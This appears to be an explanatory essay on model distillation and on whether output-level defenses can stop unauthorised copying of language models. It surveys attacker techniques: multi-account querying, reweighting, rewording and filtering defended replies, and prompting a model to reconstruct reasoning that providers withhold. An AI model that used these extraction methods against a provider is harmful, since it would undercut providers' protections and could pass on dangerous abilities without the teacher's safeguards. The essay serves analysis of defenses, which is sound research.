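# Whether useful model outputs can be made hard to distill

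## How a model is copied through its outputs, and what "hard to distill" means

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Companies do this with their own products all the time. Google's Gemini Flash models, which are small and cheap to run, come from larger Gemini models in this way, as Toner noted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). (Helen Toner leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.)

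The method also works on another company's model, because anyone who buys access to a language model receives text that can be used to train another one. A company that runs a model and sells access to it is a provider. The literature calls anyone who trains a student on a provider's outputs without permission an attacker, whether or not the training is legal. Some providers now alter, shorten or hide part of what their models return, hoping the result will still be useful to paying customers but teach a student little.

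### What a student learns from

The idea is older than chatbots. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its standard form. Their models sorted inputs into classes, such as which digit an image shows. A model of this kind computes a score zᵢ for every class i, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

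qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. The probabilities on the wrong classes contain much of what the teacher has learned. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". That ordering gives a student information about cars that the label "BMW" alone does not. At temperature 1, these probabilities are often too close to zero to affect training, so Hinton and colleagues raised T, which flattens the distribution, and trained the student to match the flattened version.

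"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that, on a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network (the teacher) made 67 test errors and a smaller one (the student) made 146 when trained normally. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. In a second experiment, the student's training material contained no images of a 3. After a correction for its bias against answering "3", the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities on other digits carried information about what a 3 looks like. The correction was tuned on the test set itself, so the figure is somewhat optimistic, and the task is very simple. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect an ability by withholding replies about it.

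A language model is a classifier of this sort run repeatedly. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, draws one, and appends it to the text. The provider can return the probabilities along with the text, or the text alone. Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.08 for the next word. A student that receives the teacher's probabilities p can adjust its own probabilities q to reduce −Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over the vocabulary. A student that receives only the text gets one drawn word, probably "Canberra", and reduces −log q(w) for that word. The average of −log q(w) over many draws approaches the full sum.

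Sampled text gives only a noisy estimate of a model's token probabilities, so an attacker who can't see the probabilities needs more text. Many providers once returned token probabilities but have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026). The restriction makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

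Training on text usually means supervised fine-tuning. The attacker collects prompts, gathers the teacher's replies, and trains the student further to assign a higher probability to each reply given its prompt. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) divides model training into pre-training, which gives the model language and general knowledge, mid-training, which adds a domain such as code or medicine, and post-training, which brings out behaviour such as following instructions or working through a maths problem. Fine-tuning on a teacher's replies generally belongs to the later stages, so the attacker needs to start with a pre-trained model. The teacher's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, stay with the provider. According to Toner, distillation cannot steal a whole model, but it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of building one.

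### Answers, reasoning and judgments

In prompt-and-reply pairs, the teacher supplies the answers. Its replies can be essays, programs, image labels or whole sequences of actions with software tools. They can also be new problems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that some attackers want tens of thousands of unique tasks to train a student on later.

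A student can also learn reasoning from its teacher. Many recent models write out step-by-step text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer. A student trained on traces learns how to break a problem down as well as what to reply. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, gives two reasons to guard a trace: it can hold information that the final answer omits, and it helps others reproduce the model's abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore show users a summary instead of the full trace for many of their models. The full trace seems more useful to a copier. In an internal OpenAI study described in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, students fine-tuned on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than students fine-tuned on summaries.

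The remaining use of the teacher is as a judge, and here the student need not train on the teacher's own prose. In reinforcement learning, the student makes several attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A simple program can score arithmetic or code, and a strong model with a list of grading criteria can score a legal memo or a research plan. Anthropic reports seeing requests that used Claude as the scorer in another company's training run. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, adds in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that an attacker can ask the judge to explain its grading, which yields reasoning along with the score.

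A defense against one use of a model's outputs can leave the other uses open. If the provider summarizes reasoning traces, a student model can still learn from the final answers, and scores can still guide its training. Skewing the wording of long replies does little to a grade of 7 out of 10, which has almost no wording to skew. The provider could return wrong grades, but developers routinely use strong models to grade other models' outputs, and wrong grades would be useless to the honest ones. A copier can also obtain one kind of output through another. Anthropic describes prompts that gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. The result may differ from the original trace, but it is still step-by-step reasoning by a strong model, delivered as an ordinary answer.

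### Why providers object, and why others do not

Providers give a commercial reason and a safety reason for guarding against distillation. The commercial reason is that a competitor can gain abilities in far less time and for far less money than they took to develop. Anthropic and the Forum also argue that a student can pick up dangerous skills, for instance in computer intrusion or biology, without the safeguards that the teacher's developer built. Neither document supports this safety argument with a test of a distilled model, but the mechanism is plausible because the attacker chooses the prompts and can leave out any that the teacher would refuse.

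Nobody in the dispute claims that distillation itself is improper. Anthropic calls it widely used and legitimate. So did the NSA, FBI and CISA in a September 2026 advisory that accused six Chinese companies of copying on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Academics distill commercial models for research, and Toner reports that most people see this as legitimate so long as the result does not compete with the provider. Mark Zuckerberg called distillation an important principle of how the open-source ecosystem works, in an August 2026 post that The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* quotes. His company, Meta, publishes models for others to build on and has a stake in the dispute, as do the providers who sell access. Toner objects on more practical grounds that many ways of clamping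 down on copying would also flag legitimate customers, and that the public evidence does not show how much Chinese developers have benefited from distillation.

### What a defense has to achieve

An output-level defense alters, shortens, summarizes or withholds the teacher's text to make it worse training material. Detection means watching accounts and traffic for patterns that suggest copying, then cutting off the accounts. Statistical tracing means planting a pattern in the teacher's text, or finding one already there, that the provider can later test for in a suspect model. Contract terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs and give the provider grounds for legal action.

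Only the output-level defense tries to make the text itself less useful to a student model that already has it. To meet Anthropic's stated aim, it must reduce the value of outputs for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers."

Let s₀ be the student's score on some test before it sees any of the teacher's outputs, s₁ its score after training on ordinary outputs, and s₂ its score after training on defended ones. The defense removes the fraction (s₁ − s₂)/(s₁ − s₀) of what the student would have gained. If a student starts at 40% and reaches 70% with ordinary outputs but 50% with defended ones, the defense has removed 20 of a possible 30 points, or two thirds. Libon and colleagues note that some strong settings of one defense leave the student worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's outputs, which puts the fraction above one. This doesn't help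 the defender further, because an attacker who sees it will throw the data away.

For the user, the corresponding quantity is the utility cost, the quality that legitimate customers lose. Researchers mostly measure it as a drop in the teacher's accuracy on a benchmark. One much-studied defense, antidistillation sampling, tilts the teacher's choice of each next token toward tokens that it estimates will harm a student. At the moderate strengths that Libon and colleagues examine, it cuts the student's accuracy by about 40% for a 20% cut in the teacher's. That ratio favours the defender, but a fifth of the accuracy is a large loss for a paying customer, who has to resend a question until a correct answer comes back. Accuracy also doesn't capture every loss to the customer. Customers who can no longer read the reasoning, or no longer receive token probabilities, may get equally correct answers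 but have a harder time checking them.

The student's score after the defense, s₂, depends on the attacker as well as the defense. A passive attacker asks each question once and trains on the replies as given, while an adaptive attacker filters the replies, rewrites them or asks again. A claim about s₂ therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do, and what resources the attacker has. Libon and colleagues' threat model has three parts: a query budget (how many calls the attacker can make), a data budget (how many distinct prompts the attacker has) and an interface profile (what the provider's service lets a customer send and see). They separate the two budgets because making another call is easier than getting another good prompt. They set no limit on filtering and training on the attacker's own machines, since the provider can't control what happens there.

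### Three meanings of "hard"

When someone says that a defense makes a model hard to distill, the claim can be any of these:

- *Impossible.* No attacker, whatever the budget or method, gets a substantially better student out of the defended outputs.
- *Uneconomic.* An attacker can do it, but at a higher price than the next-best way to the same ability.
- *Slow.* An attacker can do it at a bearable price, but only after a delay that matters.

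The claims that distilling a model is impossible, expensive, or slow need different evidence. Only a mathematical argument could establish that it is impossible, because no set of experiments covers every attacker, and a single successful attack refutes the claim. The same attack doesn't refute the claim that distillation is expensive if the attack was expensive, or the claim that it is slow if the attack took a long time.

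Whether a defense makes distillation uneconomic depends on prices. Libon and colleagues say that an attacker's budgets should reflect what the attacker could afford relative to the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in the three campaigns it described. If each exchange costs the attacker five cents (an assumed price), the total is $800,000, and a defense that forces the attacker to ask four times as often raises it to $3.2 million. That is still well below the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner estimates it costs to create a leading model. At a dollar an exchange, which is conceivable for long programming sessions, the same defense raises the total from $16 million to $64 million, which might make the attacker reconsider.

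Distillation replaces only some phases of building a leading model, so the cost of building one from scratch is probably the wrong comparison. The attacker's realistic alternative may be to pay people to write training examples, or to distill another provider's model. The advisory from the American agencies lists requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, which suggests that attackers do not depend on any one provider. If a rival's model is nearly as good and unprotected, even a mild defense can make distilling a provider's own model "uneconomic", but the attacker can use the rival's model and end up with much the same student.

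If "hard to distill" means slow to distill, the measure is time, and the value of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distill, just as AI is about to speed up AI research. Someone who believes that will value a delay of a few months highly. So will a provider that expects to sell a better model by then, since the student will always be a copy of an older model. A higher price doesn't always cause a delay, because a well-funded laboratory may pay four times as much and lose no time.

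The meaning that matters depends on why someone wants the defense. A provider protecting its investment can settle for "uneconomic" or "slow", because its income depends on staying ahead of competitors, not on keeping an ability secret forever. Concerns about safeguards are harder to satisfy, because once someone distills a dangerous ability and publishes the student's parameters, other people can use it without repeating the work. A price that deters most attackers therefore fails if one of them pays it. A delay still helps, for example by giving defenders of computer systems some time to prepare.

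## The argument that any answer useful to a person is useful training data

Some researchers think that output-level defenses are bound to fail, for a reason that doesn't depend on how any particular defense works. Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. A provider cannot tell an attacker from a customer.
2. A customer must receive correct and readable text.
3. Correct and readable text teaches a student.
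4. Therefore, whatever serves the customer serves the attacker.

If this argument holds, a provider gains nothing by looking for a cleverer defense, because any defense customers would accept will fail in the same way.

After testing nine defense settings, Jiang (2026) concludes in *DistillGuard* that "any API output that is useful to legitimate users is also useful for distillation." (An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model.) Jiang reasons that distillation copies the mapping from prompts to replies, which is also what customers pay for. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, limit the claim to defenses that act on one reply at a time. They call these "likely incapable of preventing distillation attacks due to dual-use," meaning that the same thing serves harmless and harmful ends.

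Others treat this as a matter of degree. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Distillation Game* that the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate, since an attacker can collect whatever an interface reveals into a dataset. Their strongest claim is that strong distillation is "difficult to stop". Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it "particularly challenging" to balance warning about copying with leaving room for legitimate use.

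Only Jiang states the argument strongly enough to rule out every defense, but Jiang doesn't prove it. The closest supporting result is that rewording correct replies left a student model about as good as before. That result comes from one teacher and one student, and Jiang calls it an empirical observation.

### Telling attackers from customers

A provider can't tell from a single request whether the user wants the answer itself or training data, because a mathematician who wants a proof and an attacker who wants training data about proofs can type the same words. Javaheri and colleagues use this example to show why leaving out steps doesn't solve the problem. It makes the attacker do some extra work, but it also makes the mathematician's reply worse. Some customers also train models on the outputs, as attackers do. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, describes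 developers who use a commercial model to write examples, then train a small model on them to convert PDFs into clean text. It is unclear whether the providers' terms allow this. Any change that makes the text worse for training also makes it worse for these developers.

Bulk requests are different, because a person with a question needs one answer, whereas Jiang's simulated attacker collected 10,000 replies and the campaigns that Anthropic described took over 16 million exchanges. But those 16 million came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 each, and a busy programmer could easily send that many. Javaheri and colleagues expect a set of related requests to be easier to classify than a single one, but they judge from public reports that providers' current systems mostly find campaigns after the fact.

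A provider may be able to use the difference in volume without knowing who the attackers are. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, do this through the random numbers behind each reply. Those numbers come from a starting number called a seed, so the same prompt with the same seed gives the same text. Their method works in three steps:

- The provider sorts each request into a bucket of requests with similar meaning.
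- It counts how many requests this account has already put in that bucket.
- It computes the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret key.

A customer with one account gets a fresh seed every time, so the replies have exactly the distribution they would have without this seeding. An attacker who sends one question from fifty accounts gets the same seed each time, so the fifty replies are identical, or nearly identical if the question's wording varies. The attacker therefore pays for fifty replies that provide roughly as much training data as one.

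In the test, the teacher answered each question in ten wordings, and students trained on the replies. A student built on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, began at 43.6% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It reached 73.4% with ordinary replies and 62.7% with linked ones, so the defense removed about 36% of the gain. Over all five pairings of student and test, the share removed ran from about 19% to 44%, going by the accuracies that Diao and colleagues tabulate. (Their running text gives a larger effect for two of the pairings, which doesn't match the table.)

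These figures probably overstate how well the defense works, because an attacker who asks everything ten times loses the most from duplicates. Diao and colleagues concede that an attacker who worked out the buckets could send similar questions through one account, or reword them so that they land in different buckets. An attacker who asks a few questions on each of many subjects would also lose less. Still, the defense hurts the attacker somewhat without hurting ordinary customers, even though each reply is as useful for training as before, because an attacker needs varied replies and someone with one question doesn't.

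Providers can also limit a defense to certain subjects or users. Anthropic stops its model Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and Javaheri and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this foiled a rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that field. They consider the trade-off sensible for cybersecurity but not for outputs in general. Diao and colleagues suggest that providers give academic evaluators access without linked seeds, since evaluators may have legitimate reasons to query from many accounts. A provider that can verify that some customers are honest can give them full outputs and keep the defense for everyone else. But attackers forge identities, so Sokhansanj (2026), in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, focuses on finding false accounts and the proxy networks that disguise who is asking.

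### What a customer has to receive

Javaheri and colleagues think competition prevents a provider from accepting a small loss in quality, even if copiers would lose more, because users would choose a better model with weak protection over a well-protected one that is harder to use. They guess that even a 10% relative drop in the teacher's performance would be too large for deployment. This is a judgment about the market, and nobody has measured the effect.

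Libon and colleagues raise a stronger objection. Suppose a defense makes the model answer a certain question correctly only half the time. A customer who needs the right answer will ask twice on average. An attacker can do the same, so any fair test of the defense must allow the attacker at least as many requests per question as customers now need. They call this the matched-utility budget. It grows as the defense degrades the replies further.

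Retrying works only for someone who can recognise a correct reply, so it may even help an attacker more than a customer. An attacker who takes questions from a public maths collection already has the answers and can discard wrong replies automatically. A customer with a real question often cannot check the reply and may act on a wrong answer.

So a provider has little room to make replies less correct, but more room to make them less complete, since a correct, readable reply doesn't have to include everything the model wrote. The Interconnects essay accepts training on a model's ordinary outputs but objects to extracting reasoning that the developer meant to withhold. If customers don't need that reasoning, a provider can withhold something valuable to a student model with little harm to anyone else. How often customers need it depends on what they asked for.

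### A sum and a program

Allouah and colleagues include a word problem about how far Jack drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The model might reason that a year has three four-month periods, so Jack drives 111,000 miles a year and 999,000 miles in nine years. They print a worked solution of this kind as an example of text with high value to a student, but a customer filling in a form needs only the final number.

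A customer might ask for a function that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar. The reply sorts the bookings by start time, goes through them in order, and extends the current booking whenever the next one begins before it ends. The customer has to run this code, so every line of it must arrive intact. A provider can delete the comments and the explanation, but the order of the lines still shows the method. Jiang suggests that every defense in the study fails on code because a program contains the reasoning that produced it.

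For the word problem, the provider can separate what the customer wants from most of what a student would learn, but for the program it can't. Jiang's experiment with removed reasoning appears to fit this contrast. The student's accuracy on competition maths fell from 67.8% to 31.4%, while its score on Python problems rose from 91.5% to 93.9%, a difference of four problems in 164. But the teacher's own maths score, measured on the stripped replies, fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. A model that works out a problem and then hides its working should still return the same number, so the stripping may have destroyed answers along with the working. If so, the student trained on damaged replies, and its fall is weak evidence about what correct bare answers would teach.

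Bare answers can also help an attacker. Jiang points out that a student could write its own reasoning and use the teacher's final answers to check which attempts were right. The teacher's "999,000" adds nothing if the question comes from a public collection that includes solutions, but it supplies the missing answer if the attacker wrote a new question. The student still has to work out how to reach the number by itself, so this method favours students that can already solve the problem occasionally.

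Whether a useful answer includes the working depends more on what the customer needs than on whether the task is maths or code. A proof is mathematics, but its steps are the whole product, as they are with the calendar function. A pupil who asks how to solve the problem about Jack wants the three periods and the 111,000. Customers who rely on a number may want enough of the working to check it. Providers usually compromise by showing a summary, but summaries gave Javaheri and colleagues enough to rebuild useful reasoning traces. A customer who wants a chart, however, doesn't need the program that drew it, so a provider could run the program on its own machines and return only the picture.

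Most coding work seems to leave less room to withhold the method than the calendar function does. A coding agent is a model that works through a long task with software tools, running commands, reading the errors and correcting its own mistakes. When it works on the customer's machine, its commands must arrive there in working form. Allouah and colleagues list tool-use sequences and error corrections among what an attacker can gather, so these customers receive a good part of the method along with the finished code.

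### Correct text that teaches badly

A complete and correct reply can still be poor training data. A person can skip an odd word, but supervised fine-tuning trains the student on every token. Antidistillation sampling exploits this by steering the teacher toward tokens that should harm a student. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk on the method, Kolter (2025) explains that the provider estimates the harm by calculating how much worse a small stand-in for the student would do on some task after one training step on each possible next token. The teacher's replies are mostly normal-looking solutions with strange intrusions, such as a mention of XML-RPC codes (a computing term) in a problem about middle-school students' money. *Trace Rewriting* methods also aim to harm the student, but they change the reply after the model has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized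 Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the aim as degrading the student "without compromising teacher accuracy".

If such methods worked as intended, they would refute the premise that student models can always learn from correct, readable text. Kolter doesn't claim that they have. To keep the student from gaining anything, the teacher had to give up roughly a quarter to a third of its accuracy, so part of the protection came from wrong replies. He calls the approach not yet practical and says he is sure that people could get around it by filtering the text afterwards.

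Besides filtering replies, an attacker could have another model reword every one, with instructions to keep the mathematics and drop whatever doesn't belong. Rewording removes a misleading pattern that lies in the choice of words. It may preserve one that lies in the meaning, such as a false step, but then the customer receives the false step too. Javaheri and colleagues base this argument on research into watermarks, the patterns that providers plant in text to trace it, which often disappear when someone rephrases the text. The evidence is by analogy, but both kinds of pattern are slight biases in word choice.

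An attacker also seems able to reword a teacher's replies with a small model and lose little, even if the rewording introduces errors. Jiang tested rewording as a defense, using a model of only 7 billion parameters, but the results also apply to this attack. The rewriter introduced faults into the teacher's programs, lowering the teacher's coding score by 9% to 12%. Students trained on the reworded replies still scored between 90.2% and 92.7% on code, compared with 91.5% for the student trained on the originals.

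This reply assumes that a pattern is either visible to the customer or easily lost in rewording, but some patterns may be neither. A model could consistently choose valid but roundabout methods that a student model can't extend to harder problems. A reader with one question wouldn't mind, and a rewriter told to preserve the mathematics would preserve the method too. This is speculative, and an attacker who noticed could ask for a different method, but the rewording argument doesn't prove that no such pattern exists.

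### What the argument leaves open

A defender can accept most of this argument and still try to make copying uneconomic or slow. Kolter, for example, wants closed models to stay ahead of open ones for at least a period. On this view, it hardly matters that an attacker can retry, filter and reword, as long as doing so takes enough money or time.

However, a defense has to raise costs more for attackers than for customers. One that forces everyone to ask twice for a correct answer doubles the bill for attackers and for honest customers who need correct answers. Linked seeds do better by this measure, because customers with one account pay nothing extra. Summaries of reasoning also raise costs only for the attacker when the customer didn't want the full trace, but Javaheri and colleagues describe the extra processing as costing little compared with the reinforcement learning that a serious attacker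 would do anyway.

The argument does show that a provider can keep only a limited gap between what customers get and what copiers get. Suppose customers will accept only a small loss in quality, and the provider picks the best defense within that limit. When the method is part of the product, as with programs and proofs, the attacker also receives the method and can reword it, so the student model should still gain something. Allouah and colleagues formalize the same trade-off as a game in which the teacher must stay close to its normal outputs while the student chooses which of them to learn from.

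The premises don't determine how large that remaining gain is. To conclude that a student learns as much from defended outputs as from ordinary ones, the argument would also have to assume that all correct, readable replies are equally useful for training. But a student learns far more from a full worked solution than from a bare "999,000", even though both are correct and readable.

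## What has been proved about the limits of such defenses

Proofs settle only the most extreme case, in which the attacker has unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. *OML* (2024), a proposal for releasing models while keeping control over their use, includes a proof that no scheme of its kind is perfectly secure against such an attacker, who can record the reply to every possible prompt. Real attackers have limits, so theorems about how much a limited attacker can get are more useful.

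Learning theory gives one answer, in numbers of queries. Suppose an attacker collects N answers to randomly drawn questions. By another theorem in *OML*, a provider that wants to prevent a copy with error below ε must keep

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model, δ is the chance of failure, and c is a constant. With more answers than this, the attacker can learn a copy from scratch. With fewer, the provider still isn't safe, because a student that starts from a pre-trained model may need far less data.

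*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any defense of a yes/no classifier as a rule that sometimes returns the wrong label. It proves that such a defense increases the number of questions an attacker needs by only a logarithmic factor if the attacker can make up its own questions. *QUEEN* (2024) restates a bound that favours the defender. Once a provider has altered a classifier's probabilities, no attacker can reconstruct the originals beyond a certain accuracy, though an attacker can copy a model's abilities without its exact probabilities.

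### Distillation as a game

For language models, the most developed theory is the game that Allouah and colleagues define. The provider first chooses a defended version of its model. The attacker then sees the replies and decides how heavily to weight each one in training. *DOGe* (2025) had already described distillation as a game in which the provider leads and the student follows, but its student only trains to match the teacher.

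The game needs a number v(x, y) for how much training on reply y to prompt x would help the student. It also needs names for these distributions over replies:

- P is the provider's ordinary model.
- R is the defended model that it releases.
- W is what the student in effect trains on after giving some of R's replies more weight than others.

A standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(R‖P) = Σ R(y) log(R(y)/P(y)), which is zero when the two are equal. The provider must keep the average of KL(R‖P) over prompts below a budget ε, so that customers still get something close to the ordinary model. The student must keep the average of KL(W‖R) below a budget ρ, because it can only choose among replies that the provider released. The game is then

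min over R, max over W, of the average of v(x, y), with y drawn from W.

To find the student's best move, fix R and charge the student a price of 1/η for each unit of divergence. The student then wants to maximize E_W[v] − (1/η)·KL(W‖R), where E_W is the average over W. Define

W*(y|x) = R(y|x) · exp(η·v(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the student's objective and rearranging gives

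E_W[v] − (1/η)·KL(W‖R) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(W‖W*)

with everything averaged over prompts. The student can't affect the first term on the right. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when W = W*, so W* is the best move. The student picks η so that it uses up its budget. If half of the replies are clean solutions with v = 4, the other half are garbled with v = 0, and η is 0.5, a clean reply gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a garbled one, and clean replies make up 88% of the effective training data.

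The same argument with the sign reversed gives the provider's best move against a fixed student:

R*(y|x) ∝ P(y|x) · exp(−λ·v(x, y))

The provider makes each reply less likely the more it would teach, and λ sets the strength.

This formula minimizes the average of v, which is the right target only if the student is passive and trains on the replies as received. For the full game, Allouah and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of moves exists and that the provider should instead minimize the average over prompts of log E_R[exp(η·v)]. The resulting penalty grows exponentially with v, so it is much larger for the most instructive replies. The defenses they test use the simpler formula, so even in theory those defenses are optimal only against a passive student.

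### Product-of-Experts

Choosing v turns the formula into a defense. Setting v to how much a training step on the reply would reduce the error of a proxy student (a model that stands in for the real student) gives approximately antidistillation sampling. That method takes a lot of computation because the provider needs information about the proxy's gradients (the direction in which training would move its parameters) while generating each reply.

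Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper choice, v = log P − log S, where S is the proxy student's probability for the reply. Replies count as valuable when the teacher finds them much more likely than the proxy does. The formula then simplifies to

R* ∝ P^(1−λ) · S^λ

This is a weighted product of the two models' probabilities, hence the name Product-of-Experts. The provider applies it token by token, because it can't compute the product over whole replies. Suppose only two next steps are possible in a solution, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.8 and the proxy 0.2. With a weight of 0.65 on the proxy, the released model takes the right step only about 40% of the time. So the defense protects the teacher's advantage partly by releasing a model that has less of it. The released model can still be useful, because the teacher and the proxy agree on most steps of an easy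 problem.

### How the defenses did against a reweighting student

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter teacher (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B), a 3-billion-parameter proxy (Qwen2.5-3B) and a student from a different family, Llama-3.2-3B. The tests used GSM8K and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. In each small batch, the reweighting student scored every reply by how much a training step on it would lower the student's error on a separate set of problems, then weighted the replies with the formula for W*. It sent no new queries and didn't rewrite anything.

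| Test | Defense | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Reweighting student | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85× |
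| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33× |

Reweighting gained nothing on undefended replies, so its benefit comes from undoing the defense. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling removed about 41% of the gain from distillation against a passive student, but about 9% against the reweighting student. Product-of-Experts removed about 32% and 13%. These gains are measured from the untrained student's score of 0.76%, which may be so low partly because some answers were in the wrong format. A higher score would raise all four percentages. The pattern is the same on MATH, but there the student learned little even from undefended replies and the results varied more between runs.

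Reweighting probably works because antidistillation sampling damages some replies far more than others. One of its replies, to a question about empty seats on an aeroplane, was little more than the word "raid" repeated several times and a copy of the question. Deleting the obviously bad replies helps less than reweighting. Allouah and colleagues removed every reply that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This raised the passive student's score by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against Product-of-Experts. The reweighting student, trained on the unfiltered replies, still scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher.

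The attack assumes that the attacker has a separate set of good problems to score against (2,246 for GSM8K), which is easy to get in school mathematics but harder in a specialised field. Allouah and colleagues say the test is otherwise lenient on the defenses, because a serious attacker could also ask the model again or rewrite its answers.

The defenses are also sensitive to the choice of proxy. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, antidistillation sampling at its old strength reduced the teacher's GSM8K accuracy to 21%, and they had to retune the method. Product-of-Experts kept working at its old setting, though the teacher's accuracy fell to 78%.

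Allouah and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade how easily a reader could check each step of the reasoning that customers would receive. Product-of-Experts got more high grades than antidistillation sampling on both tests, and a human grader's marks on 30 replies agreed fairly well with the model's. They also looked at the replies behind a trace rewriting result in which the student fell from 57.7% to 8.6% while the teacher improved slightly. The student learned little because the median reasoning trace in the published training set had shrunk from 240 words to 2.

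### Measuring the information in a model's scores

The game takes the value of a reply as given. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure what leaks when a provider returns its scores for every possible next token along with the text. These scores, called logits, are the zᵢ in the softmax formula. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) reviews proofs that a learner who sees all the logits can extract certain kinds of model efficiently.

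The scores carry information about the text that came before, because the runners-up for the next word depend on it. Let X be the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's scores. Fang and colleagues measure the leak as the conditional mutual information

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Z, Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In words, it is how much the scores reduce someone's uncertainty about the preceding text if that person already knows the correct next token. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) had applied the same quantity to classifiers, and reported that models protected by a range of earlier defenses could still be distilled.

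The defense multiplies the scores by a matrix M before the provider returns them, so that Z′ = MZ. Fang and colleagues prove that for any such matrix

I(X; Z′ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y)

because anyone who has Z can compute Z′, so Z′ can't contain information that Z lacks. The theorem is correct but weak, since it allows the two sides to be equal. Their M is the identity matrix plus a small correction, and almost every matrix of that form is invertible. Someone who knew M could then recover Z exactly, and no information would have been lost. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any protection.

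Any protection has to come from how Fang and colleagues train M. The training keeps the correct token's score high and turns the gradient a proxy student would receive away from the one ordinary scores would produce. By the end of training, the two gradients were about 100 degrees apart. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that turning the gradient reduces the information in the scores.

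On GSM8K, the defense lowered the accuracy of students it wasn't tuned against by 4.5 points on average. The largest drop the paper highlights was for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 62.9% to 51.0%. But the same student scored 58.8% when it trained on worked answers and ignored the teacher's scores. An attacker who notices that the scores are harmful can do the same and lose about 4 points instead of 12. On 500 problems from MATH, the defense lowered the teacher's accuracy from 53.8% to 50.4% and that of the student Qwen2.5-3B from 50.8% to 44.0%. The student reached 49.4% when it trained without the scores.

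So a defense of this kind can remove only the benefit the scores add to the text, which in these cases is 1 to 4 points. A provider can do that more simply by not returning the scores. A low value of I(X; Z | Y) also doesn't mean that a student can't learn. If the scores contained no information beyond the correct token, the value would be zero, and the student could still train on the tokens.

### Defenses that only inspect queries

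A provider could instead leave its replies unchanged and try to detect attackers from their questions. Canetti and Karchmer (2021) proved a limit on this approach, though for much simpler models. Their paper, *Covert Learning*, considers a learner who queries an unknown function while an observer sees every query and answer. In its opening example, a biologist wants to learn from experiments in a public laboratory without anyone else learning from them.

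A covert learning algorithm has to satisfy these conditions:

- *Completeness.* With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds a hypothesis whose error is within ε of the best one in the class that it chose to search.
- *Privacy.* An efficient program that has only random examples of the function, and doesn't know which class the learner chose, can produce a fake record of queries and answers that no efficient observer can tell from the real one.

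"Efficient" means running in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

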